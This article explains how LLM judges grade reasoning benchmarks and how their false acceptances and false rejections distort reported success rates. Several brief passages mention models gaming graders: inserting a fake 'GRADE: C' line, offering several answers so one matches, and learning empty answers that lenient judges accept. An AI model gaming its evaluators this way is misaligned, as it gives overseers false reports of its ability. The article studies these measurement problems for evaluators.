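# LLM judges in reasoning evaluations: how grading errors change reported success rates

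## What an LLM judge does and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. In reasoning evaluations, which test models on questions from mathematics, the sciences and similar fields, the judge usually decides only whether each answer is correct. Evaluators report the share of answers the judge accepted, and readers take it as the model's success rate. Because the judge makes mistakes, this share (the judged success rate) can differ from the share of answers that are actually correct (the true success rate). How much the difference matters depends on which mistakes the judge makes, how often it makes them, and whether the reader wants an absolute figure or only a comparison between models.

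The practice spread from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named it "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They used GPT-4 instead of people to judge chatbot replies, and its choices matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Exams with definite answers soon adopted the method. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade answers to 2,500 very hard academic questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, says in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated grading, often by an LLM, is now "increasingly central" to measuring AI capabilities.

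### From a question to a success rate

Suppose a benchmark question is "For which real numbers x does the fraction 1/(x + 4) have a value?" The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). The model under test receives the question and instructions on format. Phan and colleagues ask for explicit reasoning and then a final answer; *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked revision of their exam, specifies that the final answer go inside a LaTeX box. The model works through the problem and ends with "all real numbers except −4".

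The final answer then has to be found in what may be pages of working. *HLE-Verified* uses a separate extraction prompt, which asks for the boxed answer or, if there is no box, the final conclusion. Other evaluations combine extraction and grading in one call. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a medical benchmark that takes most of its grading prompt from Humanity's Last Exam, has the judge give the extracted final answer ("None" if there is no exact one), an explanation based only on comparing it with the reference answer, and a "yes" or "no" verdict.

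To grade the example correctly, the judge has to match a phrase in English with a union of two intervals that describes the same set. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give this pair as a reason for using an LLM to grade the short answers in their olympiad benchmark.

A program has to extract the verdict from the judge's written response. In Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the judge by default reasons first and then ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. The program uses the last grade it finds, so if the tested model inserts "GRADE: C" in its answer and the judge repeats it while reasoning, the program ignores it in favor of the judge's final grade. If the evaluator doesn't specify a grader, Inspect uses the tested model to grade its own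 answers.

Each C becomes a 1, each I becomes a 0, and the mean over all questions is the judged success rate. This step involves a choice, because some answers never get a verdict. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer counts as wrong if a pattern-matching scorer can extract nothing from it, but is left out of the average if the judge's verdict on it is unreadable. Suppose a judge accepts one of four answers and rejects another, scoring crashes on the third, and the verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports a success rate of 50%, calculated from the first two answers. If unreadable verdicts are more common on long or difficult answers, the average will describe a somewhat easier test than the evaluator intended.

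### Why simpler graders were not enough

Expert human graders are the gold standard but are slow and expensive, according to *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Cheap string matching often falls short because the same correct answer can be written in many ways. In an example from *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a collection of school exam questions, an exact-match rule marks "Option A is correct" as wrong because the reference answer is "A". Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that exact matching fell 26 percentage points short of the human graders' level of agreement on 400 trivia questions.

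A looser rule accepts any response that contains the reference answer. This fixes most of these cases, but it also marks a response that wavers between Paris and Lyon as correct, because the response contains "Paris". For mathematics, UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists a better tool, which recognises equal fractions, roots, sets and matrices in different notation. The tool can't grade answers in ordinary prose, and Luong and colleagues object that limiting benchmarks to answers that software can parse narrows the range of problems they can include.

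Multiple choice avoids the problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. This makes scoring easy, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen observe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, but open answers give a fuller picture of what a model can do. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options yields 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. A good part of these tests can therefore be solved by telling right-looking options from wrong-looking ones, though Chandak and colleagues note that this does not prove the models under test take such shortcuts when they can also read the question. When the team removed the options from a set of graduate-level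 science questions and had models write their own answers, accuracy dropped by more than 20%.

Free-form answers, then, need a grader that can read.

### Different tasks under one name

"LLM-as-a-judge" covers several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, and judges' performance on one is weak evidence of their performance on the others.

In the pipeline above, the judge compares a final answer with a reference answer, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. The judge has to recognise whether the two expressions mean the same thing in the context of the question, but it need not be able to solve the problem. Answer matching is usually the easiest of the tasks, though they give a counterexample. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking the submitted graph for a cycle is simple, but deciding whether it has the same structure as the reference graph can be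 very hard.

A judge may also have to decide correctness without a reference answer. One prompt in *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the judge a problem and an answer and asks it to mark the answer's correctness as true or false. The grading is then limited by how well the judge knows the subject, and the answer it is shown can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, grading each twice with the order of the responses swapped. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. In at least one case it misjudged the answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so the numbers have little bearing on today's judges, but it is still useful to know that a judge can fail in this way.

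A judge may also have to grade the whole solution, because a faulty argument can end in a correct final answer. For olympiad proofs, Luong and colleagues give the judge the problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and the judge grades the proof on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the judge sees the reasoning for a multiple-choice question with the final answer letter removed, and says whether that reasoning suffices to reach the correct answer. The response may still state its answer earlier. To turn points into a success rate, someone must decide how many points count as a success. The error measures below assume that this decision has been made and that every verdict is a yes or a no.

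In preference judging, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the result is a win rate. One response wins even when both are right or both are wrong. The 80% agreement figure from 2023 concerns which chatbot reply people preferred, so it is not evidence that an LLM can judge correctness, though some evaluators cite it that way.

### Counting the errors

Counting a judge's errors requires answers with both the judge's verdict and a trustworthy label. In practice, the label comes from a human grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the true success rate this way, as the share of answers that humans would call correct. Here is an invented set of 100 graded answers.

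| | Actually correct | Actually incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The true success rate is 60% and the judged success rate is 62%. The judge made 14 errors: 8 false acceptances (incorrect answers it accepted) and 6 false rejections (correct answers it rejected).

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer. The first column gives 54/60, or 90%. Specificity is the probability that the judge rejects an incorrect answer. The second column gives 32/40, or 80%. Lee and colleagues write q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, so the false rejection rate is 1 − q₁ (here 10%) and the false acceptance rate is 1 − q₀ (here 20%). Much of the literature calls sensitivity "recall" or "true positive rate".

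Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the top row, that is 54/62, or 87%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision changes with the model under test even when the judge behaves the same way. If the same judge grades 100 answers from a weak model that got only 10 right, it accepts 9 of the 10 correct answers and 18 of the 90 incorrect ones, so its precision falls to 9/27, or 33%.

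Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of all answers on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Here it is (54 + 32)/100, or 86%. Agreement can be high even when the judge is useless. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with the humans on 60 of these 100 answers, and on 90 if the model under test were strong enough that the humans accepted 90. Some researchers therefore prefer statistics such as kappa, which account for agreement by chance.

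Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. It equals the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. The judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. A judge that tosses a coin also has an expected J of 0.

Two published tables of the same form show how much these measures can differ. Luong and colleagues compared their short-answer judge with human grades on 800 olympiad answers and found 1 false acceptance and 8 false rejections. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared its judge with human raters on answers from GPT-4o. False acceptances made up 0.9% of all answers and false rejections 10.8%. The measures below are calculated from the counts in these tables.

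| | Invented judge | Luong and colleagues | *Beyond Case Law* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate (human labels) | 60% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| Judged success rate | 62% | 64.8% | 62.1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Precision | 87% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Agreement | 86% | 98.9% | 88.3% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The invented judge and the legal judge have nearly the same agreement, but the first gives a success rate 2 points too high and the second gives one 10 points too low. The invented judge's two kinds of error almost cancel. Nearly all of the legal judge's errors are wrong rejections. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but incomplete, which human raters accepted.

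The legal judge shows why "imprecise grading" is ambiguous. In everyday speech, it means grading with mistakes of either kind. In statistics, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so false rejections don't affect it. The legal judge's precision is excellent, at 98.6%, even though it rejects 15% of the correct answers. Specialists can mislabel these measures too. Luong and colleagues report 98.9% for the class of correct answers, but their counts give 98.5% for that class; 98.9% is the agreement over all 800 answers.

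A judge's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while the balance between lenient and strict errors changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested recent judges on accuracy classification with prompts of different lengths. With a basic prompt, the judges were right 96.6% of the time, and 81% of their errors were lenient. With a long prompt, they were right 96.0% of the time, but only 52% of their errors were lenient. Lenient errors fell from about 330 to about 250, while strict errors rose from about 76 to about 226. Accuracy was much lower on the cases the benchmark classes as ambiguous, where the judges were right only 62% to 66% of the time.

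### Sampling error and judge bias

A success rate from 100 questions would be uncertain even with a perfect judge, because another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. This variation is called random sampling error. For a judged success rate p over n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.62 and n = 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 52% to 72%. Using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, NIST, the US standards agency, showed that more elaborate regression models often quantify this uncertainty more precisely.

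Adding questions shrinks this error but not the judge's bias, the systematic gap between the judged success rate and the true one. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example goes from 100 questions to 10,000, with the same model and the same judge. The interval narrows to roughly 61% to 63%, which excludes the true success rate of 60%. With 100 questions, the interval was wide enough to include the true rate despite the bias. More generally, Lee and colleagues note that the uncertainty from the test set vanishes as the number of questions grows, while an imperfect judge's bias remains, with a size and direction that depend on both the judge and the true success rate. An ordinary error bar does not account for this bias. Even so, most existing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them using rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly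 Bad Judges* (2026).

Judges also add some randomness. UK AISI warns that, with a provider's default settings, grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next. Grading every answer ten times and averaging the grades reduces this variation. But if the judge accepts a wrong answer in eight of the ten runs, the model still gets 0.8 of the credit for a correct answer under averaging, and full credit under a majority vote.

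## Comparing a final answer with a reference answer

When a reference answer is available, a judge only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. It may still take the wrong part of the response as the final answer or miss that two expressions are equal. The benchmark can also cause errors. If a question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong, even a perfect comparison can mark correct answers as incorrect. Rule-based checkers, which compare answers by fixed rules, have the same problems. Many mathematics benchmarks still use them, either alone or before an LLM judge.

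### Finding the final answer

Suppose a word problem asks how many apples a farmer sold, and a response ends with "The answer is 18, which leaves 6 in the basket." A program that takes the last number extracts 6 and marks a correct answer wrong. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a safer method for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its program first looks for the benchmark's own answer marker, a boxed answer or the words "the answer is", and uses the last number only if it finds none of them. For the harder problems in the MATH dataset, the program takes the boxed expression, and most of the experiments count an answer as wrong if the algebra software can't parse it.

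*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, reports that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

An LLM judge can read the whole response instead. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built on Korea's university entrance exam, uses GPT-5 this way. On questions with integer answers, fixed rules recovered a final answer from only 74.1% of 95,072 responses. On those responses, the rules and the judge agreed 99.31% of the time. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge marked the answer correct and the rules marked it wrong. Together, the disagreements make the judge's success rate only 0.3 points higher over some 70,000 responses. The comparison leaves out the quarter of responses in which the rules found no answer, where a judge is most needed.

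### Equivalent forms and units

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. One question asks for an angle; the reference answer is π/4 and the model wrote 45°. The other asks for the number of points where diagonals cross inside a convex polygon with n sides, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of n, and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same number written out. The first example also shows why a grader needs the question. The numbers 45 and π/4 are not equal, and the two answers match only because the question asks for an angle.

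A more elaborate checker doesn't necessarily solve this. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, scores an answer by how much editing would turn it into the reference expression. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that PHYBench gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) when the reference answer was √6·P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 gives the second.

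LLM judges also make such mistakes, though those in this audit are subtler. A question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain when their separation x is small. The model gave a general formula and its limit for small x, −3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²), with a minus sign to show attraction. The reference answer was 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², and the grader rejected the response. The physicist who reviewed the case said the answers were the same because the sign is only a convention.

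Formatting causes many wrong rejections. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning by construction, so every rejection is an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. The checker would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Xin points out that real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages don't measure the error in a benchmark score. But they show that a score can depend on settings that papers almost never report.

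False acceptances are rarer with rule-based checkers, but one of the four produced them predictably because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. If the correct answer to a counting problem is 20,160, for example, that checker also accepts 20,161. Xin found that it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

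### Partial answers and underspecified questions

If a question asks for all real solutions of x² = 4, a grader should reject "2" as incomplete and accept "2 and −2" in either order. Rule-based checkers have trouble even with answers this simple. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) names comparing lists with sets as a weak point of Math-Verify. Longer answers give a checker more chances to make a mistake. In one physics problem that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the checker gave a four-part answer about a diver a score of zero, although every part matched the reference.

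The opposite risk is that a judge accepts a wrong final answer because the intermediate results are correct. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts the model correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, which gives 35/384 instead of 192. A model might also game a judge by offering several answers to raise the chance that one matches the reference. Chandak and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it.

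Some questions have more correct answers than the benchmark accepts. This is common when evaluators remove the options from a multiple-choice question. For example, "Which of these numbers is prime: 12, 13, 15 or 18?" has one answer, but if it is rewritten without options as "Name a prime between 10 and 20", it has four. A judge that compares the response "17" with the reference answer "13" will reject it. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough without their options and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half of them. They suggest writing more specific questions or supplying a list of acceptable answers.

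Questions written by experts for free-form answers can have the same defect. One problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, is to find the lowest energy of a magnetic system with coupling strength 1. The wording leaves unclear whether the coupling multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four because the formula multiplies two operators. A correct solution is therefore marked wrong if it uses a different convention from the reference answer. The experts who worked with Ansari and colleagues fixed the question by writing out the formula.

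### Wrong reference answers

Another question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are apparent angles between stars in a group of four. The reference answer was −√2, which can't be right because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The expert reviewer traced the error to the last line of arithmetic and confirmed the model's answer, 2 − √2. A judge that follows its instructions and only compares the two answers will reject the correct one, and a human grader who uses the same answer key will too. High agreement between the judge and such graders is therefore not evidence that the key is right.

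*HLE-Verified* sorted the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam into 668 that reviewers confirmed without changes, 1,143 that experts revised, and 689 whose validity they couldn't settle. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose statement or reference answer had been wrong.

Ansari and colleagues report a larger effect for the physics part of the exam. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. Physicists then reviewed the 98 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to a defective question or reference answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing those 86 questions raised the model's average score on separate runs from 47.3% to 78.7%.

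The team removed only questions that the model had failed, which raises the score even if no grade changes. The same number of accepted answers that gives 47.3% on 202 questions gives 82% on 116. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the physicists' judgment that the 86 removed questions were defective. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, and in 13 of those cases one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. Nobody checked the questions the model had passed, so the audit can't show how often the model got credit for matching a wrong reference answer. The audit seems to be good evidence that this part of the exam has many defective questions, but much weaker evidence that the model's true success rate is 78.7%.

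CritPt suggests how much the answer key and the grader together can change a reported score. Its official reference answers are secret, so the physicists derived their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, against a published 32.3% on all 70. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. The new answer key could also explain some of it, since the physicists were allowed to use AI tools as long as they verified the results.

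Benchmark authors can catch some of these errors before release. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had to write out a full solution to each question, which in several cases exposed a mistake and changed the answer. Later they reviewed one another's questions, an LLM searched for mistakes, and the authors rechecked every question that no model had solved. Like the physics audit, that last step misses any wrong reference answer that a model happens to match.

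### Rule-based checkers and LLM judges compared

In the most direct comparison, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label whether each matched its reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). Three rule-based checkers then graded the answers of one strong model. Their precision was about 99% or higher on every dataset, but their sensitivity was lower and varied more. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset, sensitivity ranged from 78% for a simple string matcher to 88% for the best checker.

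Tao and colleagues tested some of the same graders on 750 answers to problems that are unusually hard to grade.

| Grader | Answers graded | Precision | Sensitivity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matcher (rules) | Skywork-OR1 | over 99% | 78% | Huang and colleagues |
| Math-Verify (rules) | MATH | over 99% | 95% | Huang and colleagues |
| Math-Verify (rules) | Skywork-OR1 | 99% | 88% | Huang and colleagues |
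| Qwen2.5-7B (general LLM) | Skywork-OR1 | 98% | 88% | Huang and colleagues |
| general-verifier (LLM trained to grade) | Skywork-OR1 | 98% | 96% | Huang and colleagues |
| Math-Verify (rules) | hard-to-grade set | 96% | 39% | Tao and colleagues |
| general-verifier (LLM trained to grade) | hard-to-grade set | 89% | 50% | Tao and colleagues |

LLM judges are not always more accurate than rule-based checkers. A small general model from 2024 did no better than Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, while an even smaller model trained for grading did much better. On the hard-to-grade set, the trained model accepted only half of the correct answers, while another rule-based checker accepted 68%. These figures are low partly because half of that set consists of problems that people picked for answer formats that graders often misjudge. Still, the same two graders had very different results in the two tests,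 so a grader's sensitivity on one collection of answers may not carry over to another.

A checker's sensitivity may also differ between models. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's sensitivity averaged 92% for the two models that reason at length, which was lower than for weaker models. They attribute this to stronger models solving more complex problems, whose answers are harder for rules to match. If so, a rule-based checker lowers the reported success rate more for stronger models. The models they tested are now old, and they didn't test whether the trend continues.

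The survey by Gupta and Joshi also gathers figures showing that rule-based checkers reject correct answers. On general science questions, the checkers' sensitivity fell to between 35% and 58%. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, although this is a share of the rejections, not a false rejection rate. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. An LLM grader in the same study rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Youden's J was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the LLM.

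Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers and LLM graders mostly err by accepting incorrect ones, but they report one model that accepted only 2% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The tendency is only a reasonable first guess about how an untested judge will err.

Some LLM graders accept answers with no content, a weakness that rule-based graders largely lack. According to the survey, GPT-4o accepted single symbols or stock phrases that usually open a solution in 14.6% of cases on average, and Llama-3-70B accepted them in 80.6%. This matters most when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to give such answers. In an ordinary evaluation, the tested model gets no such feedback, but the judge could still accept an empty or broken response.

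Some evaluators combine the two methods. *StudyBench* (2026) applies rules first and sends only the rejected answers to an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 6,720 answers from a small model, the rules accepted 739 and the LLM accepted another 1,753. The success rate is 11% with the rules alone and 37% with both. If the LLM's verdicts are all correct, the rules had a sensitivity of only 30%, but the comparison has no human labels to check those verdicts against.

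### Answer matching tested against human graders

Chandak and colleagues ran the most complete test of LLM judges that see a reference answer. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ). For yes-or-no verdicts, Pₑ = a² + (1 − a)², where a is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. The hypothetical judge from the previous section, with 86% agreement, has a π of 0.71.

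In the first experiment, access to the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the judge. The judges graded answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest problems in MATH. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached a π of 0.97 (roughly 98.5% agreement) with the reference. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 (roughly 99%) with the reference but only 0.72 (roughly 86%) without it. The percentages are calculated from π, given that about half of the answers were correct.

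The ground truth here was Math-Verify, which also makes errors, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.98 means little. The gap between 0.72 and 0.98 is much too large for those errors to explain. Rules can also grade these problems fairly well, so an evaluator has less need of an LLM judge for them.

For answers in ordinary language, the team used MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They removed the multiple-choice options and graded 800 responses from four leading models by hand. The annotators compared each response with the reference answer, used web searches and calculators, and spent more than a minute per response on average. The analysis covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators thought were specific enough and had a single correct answer.

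On these questions, Qwen3-4B came close to the level of agreement between two humans, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of human disagreement. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were false acceptances. The results support using an LLM to match answers when the question is clear and has one answer. They don't cover ambiguous questions, which the team filtered out, or wrong reference answers, since the human graders relied on the reference answers too.

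The study also found that several models changed rank when free-form answers replaced multiple choice. This happened because writing an answer is a different task from picking one, and some models are relatively better at it. Judge error does not explain the changes, since the rankings stayed highly stable when the team kept the free-form answers and changed only the matching model.

### Which judge to use

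Current benchmarks use different judges. Humanity's Last Exam used o3-mini, *KCSAT-ML* specifies the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and *StudyBench* uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash after applying its rules. UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate physics problems, combines algebra software with an optional judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ansari and colleagues replaced that judge with a newer model for their audit.

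*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, none of which were multiple choice or included images. The judges saw the question, Gemini's answer and the reference answer. The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

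These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because the ground truth came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the designs gave the same verdict, that verdict became the correct label, even if it was mistaken. People decided only the remaining 47 cases. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, so no judge could be marked wrong on those.

The differences between judges are more informative than the overall error rate. Reasoning effort made no measurable difference to accuracy or to the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. The choice of model shifted that balance even more than the length of the prompt did. On the 124 answers where the designs agreed almost unanimously, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient under every design, with false acceptances making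 up at least 96.6% of its errors. The paper suggests that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favor answers from a related model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them all. The experiment included no answers from other developers' models, so it can't separate this from general leniency. Two designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers on average, and on 36.5% of the 47 that people had to decide.

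## Judging without a reference answer and grading whole solutions

Without a reference answer, a judge grading a calculation usually has to solve the problem itself, so it can fail on the same hard questions as the model it is grading. A reference answer removes much of that work. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it correctly when given the reference.

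### Mistakes that the judge and the model share

Suppose a judge solves each question and accepts a response only if it matches the judge's own answer. If the judge and the model reach the same wrong answer, the judge accepts it. If only the model is right, the judge rejects a correct answer. When each question has one correct answer, the gap between the judged success rate p and the true success rate θ is

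p − θ = P(both wrong, with the same answer) − P(only the model right).

Questions that both get right add equally to p and θ, so they cancel out. In an invented example, the judge can solve 80 of 100 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 15 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
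| True success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Judged success rate | 64% | 78% |

The weaker model gains 4 points and the stronger one loses 12, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. The stronger model still ranks first here, but the order can reverse in other cases. For example, a perfect model would score only 80%, the judge's own success rate, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100%.

The example assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this average in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for pairs of models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, using 71 models' recorded answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, and at that rate the weaker model's score in the example would exactly match its true accuracy. On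 a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions rather than the models. A wrong option may be especially tempting, which misleads a judge just as much as shared training would. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error. A judge that accepts their answer is then right.

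Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge inflated the success rates of models weaker than itself and deflated those of stronger ones. The judges never read any reasoning. Reading it might help a judge avoid an error or might lead it into one, so the size of the effect could be quite different in practice.

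Some judges also inflated the scores of models from their own provider more than those of other models. The provider seems to explain only a small part of the shared errors, though. On HELM, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company than other pairs of similar accuracy did. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 7 points, with another 8 if the models had the same base architecture. Accuracy mattered more than the provider on HELM, where raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added roughly 5 points, although more accurate models also make fewer errors. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps somewhat, but most of the agreement remains.

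### Marking physics with and without a solution

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, most worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The judges were tested with no solution, a correct solution and a deliberately false one. Without a solution, their marks were off by an average of 9% to 19% of the marks available, depending on the model. With the correct solution, they were off by 7% to 11%. Individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 5%.

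When they had no reference solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but left out the air pressure on the surface, which brings the total to 28 million. Yeadon and colleagues think the judges accepted answers because they looked plausible. The judges may also have made the same omission, and the marks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Combining judges doesn't help when all of them are wrong. Averaging the five judges' marks gave an error of 13%, worse than Gemini's 9% on its own.

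With the correct solution, these 13 cases fell to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five judges gave zero rose from 9 to 12. These rejections often involved rough estimates or rounding. For example, the judges gave no marks to 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. A reference answer doesn't specify how much rounding to allow, and it may make the judge stricter about small differences.

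When the judges were given a false solution, the average error rose to between 22% and 38%. The prompt told them to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly, so they were largely doing as instructed. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports the opposite failure: judges often disregarded a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Perhaps a judge can recall a fact more easily than it can redo a calculation, especially since the physics judges had to give a mark without writing out any working, but this is only a guess. An evaluator can't assume that a judge will always follow a wrong reference or always catch one.

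The results also depended heavily on the format. Yeadon and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the responses with the human markers' ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.69 on 771 university exam questions without solutions, and between 0.84 and 0.91 on scientific plots. On 55 sets of short essays, no judge's ranking was distinguishable from chance.

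The human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so there was hardly an order for the judges to match. When the judges saw sample essays with their marks, the average error of their combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, but their ranking did not improve. They had mostly learned that essays tend to get a mark in the sixties. A small average error is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good work from bad.

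### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

A correct final answer can come from a faulty argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues describe models that checked a few small cases, saw a pattern and asserted without proof that it held for all cases. They also describe the reverse, in which the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a problem's conditions but put only the number 2 in its answer box. A judge that looks only at final answers can wrongly accept the first kind of solution and wrongly reject the second.

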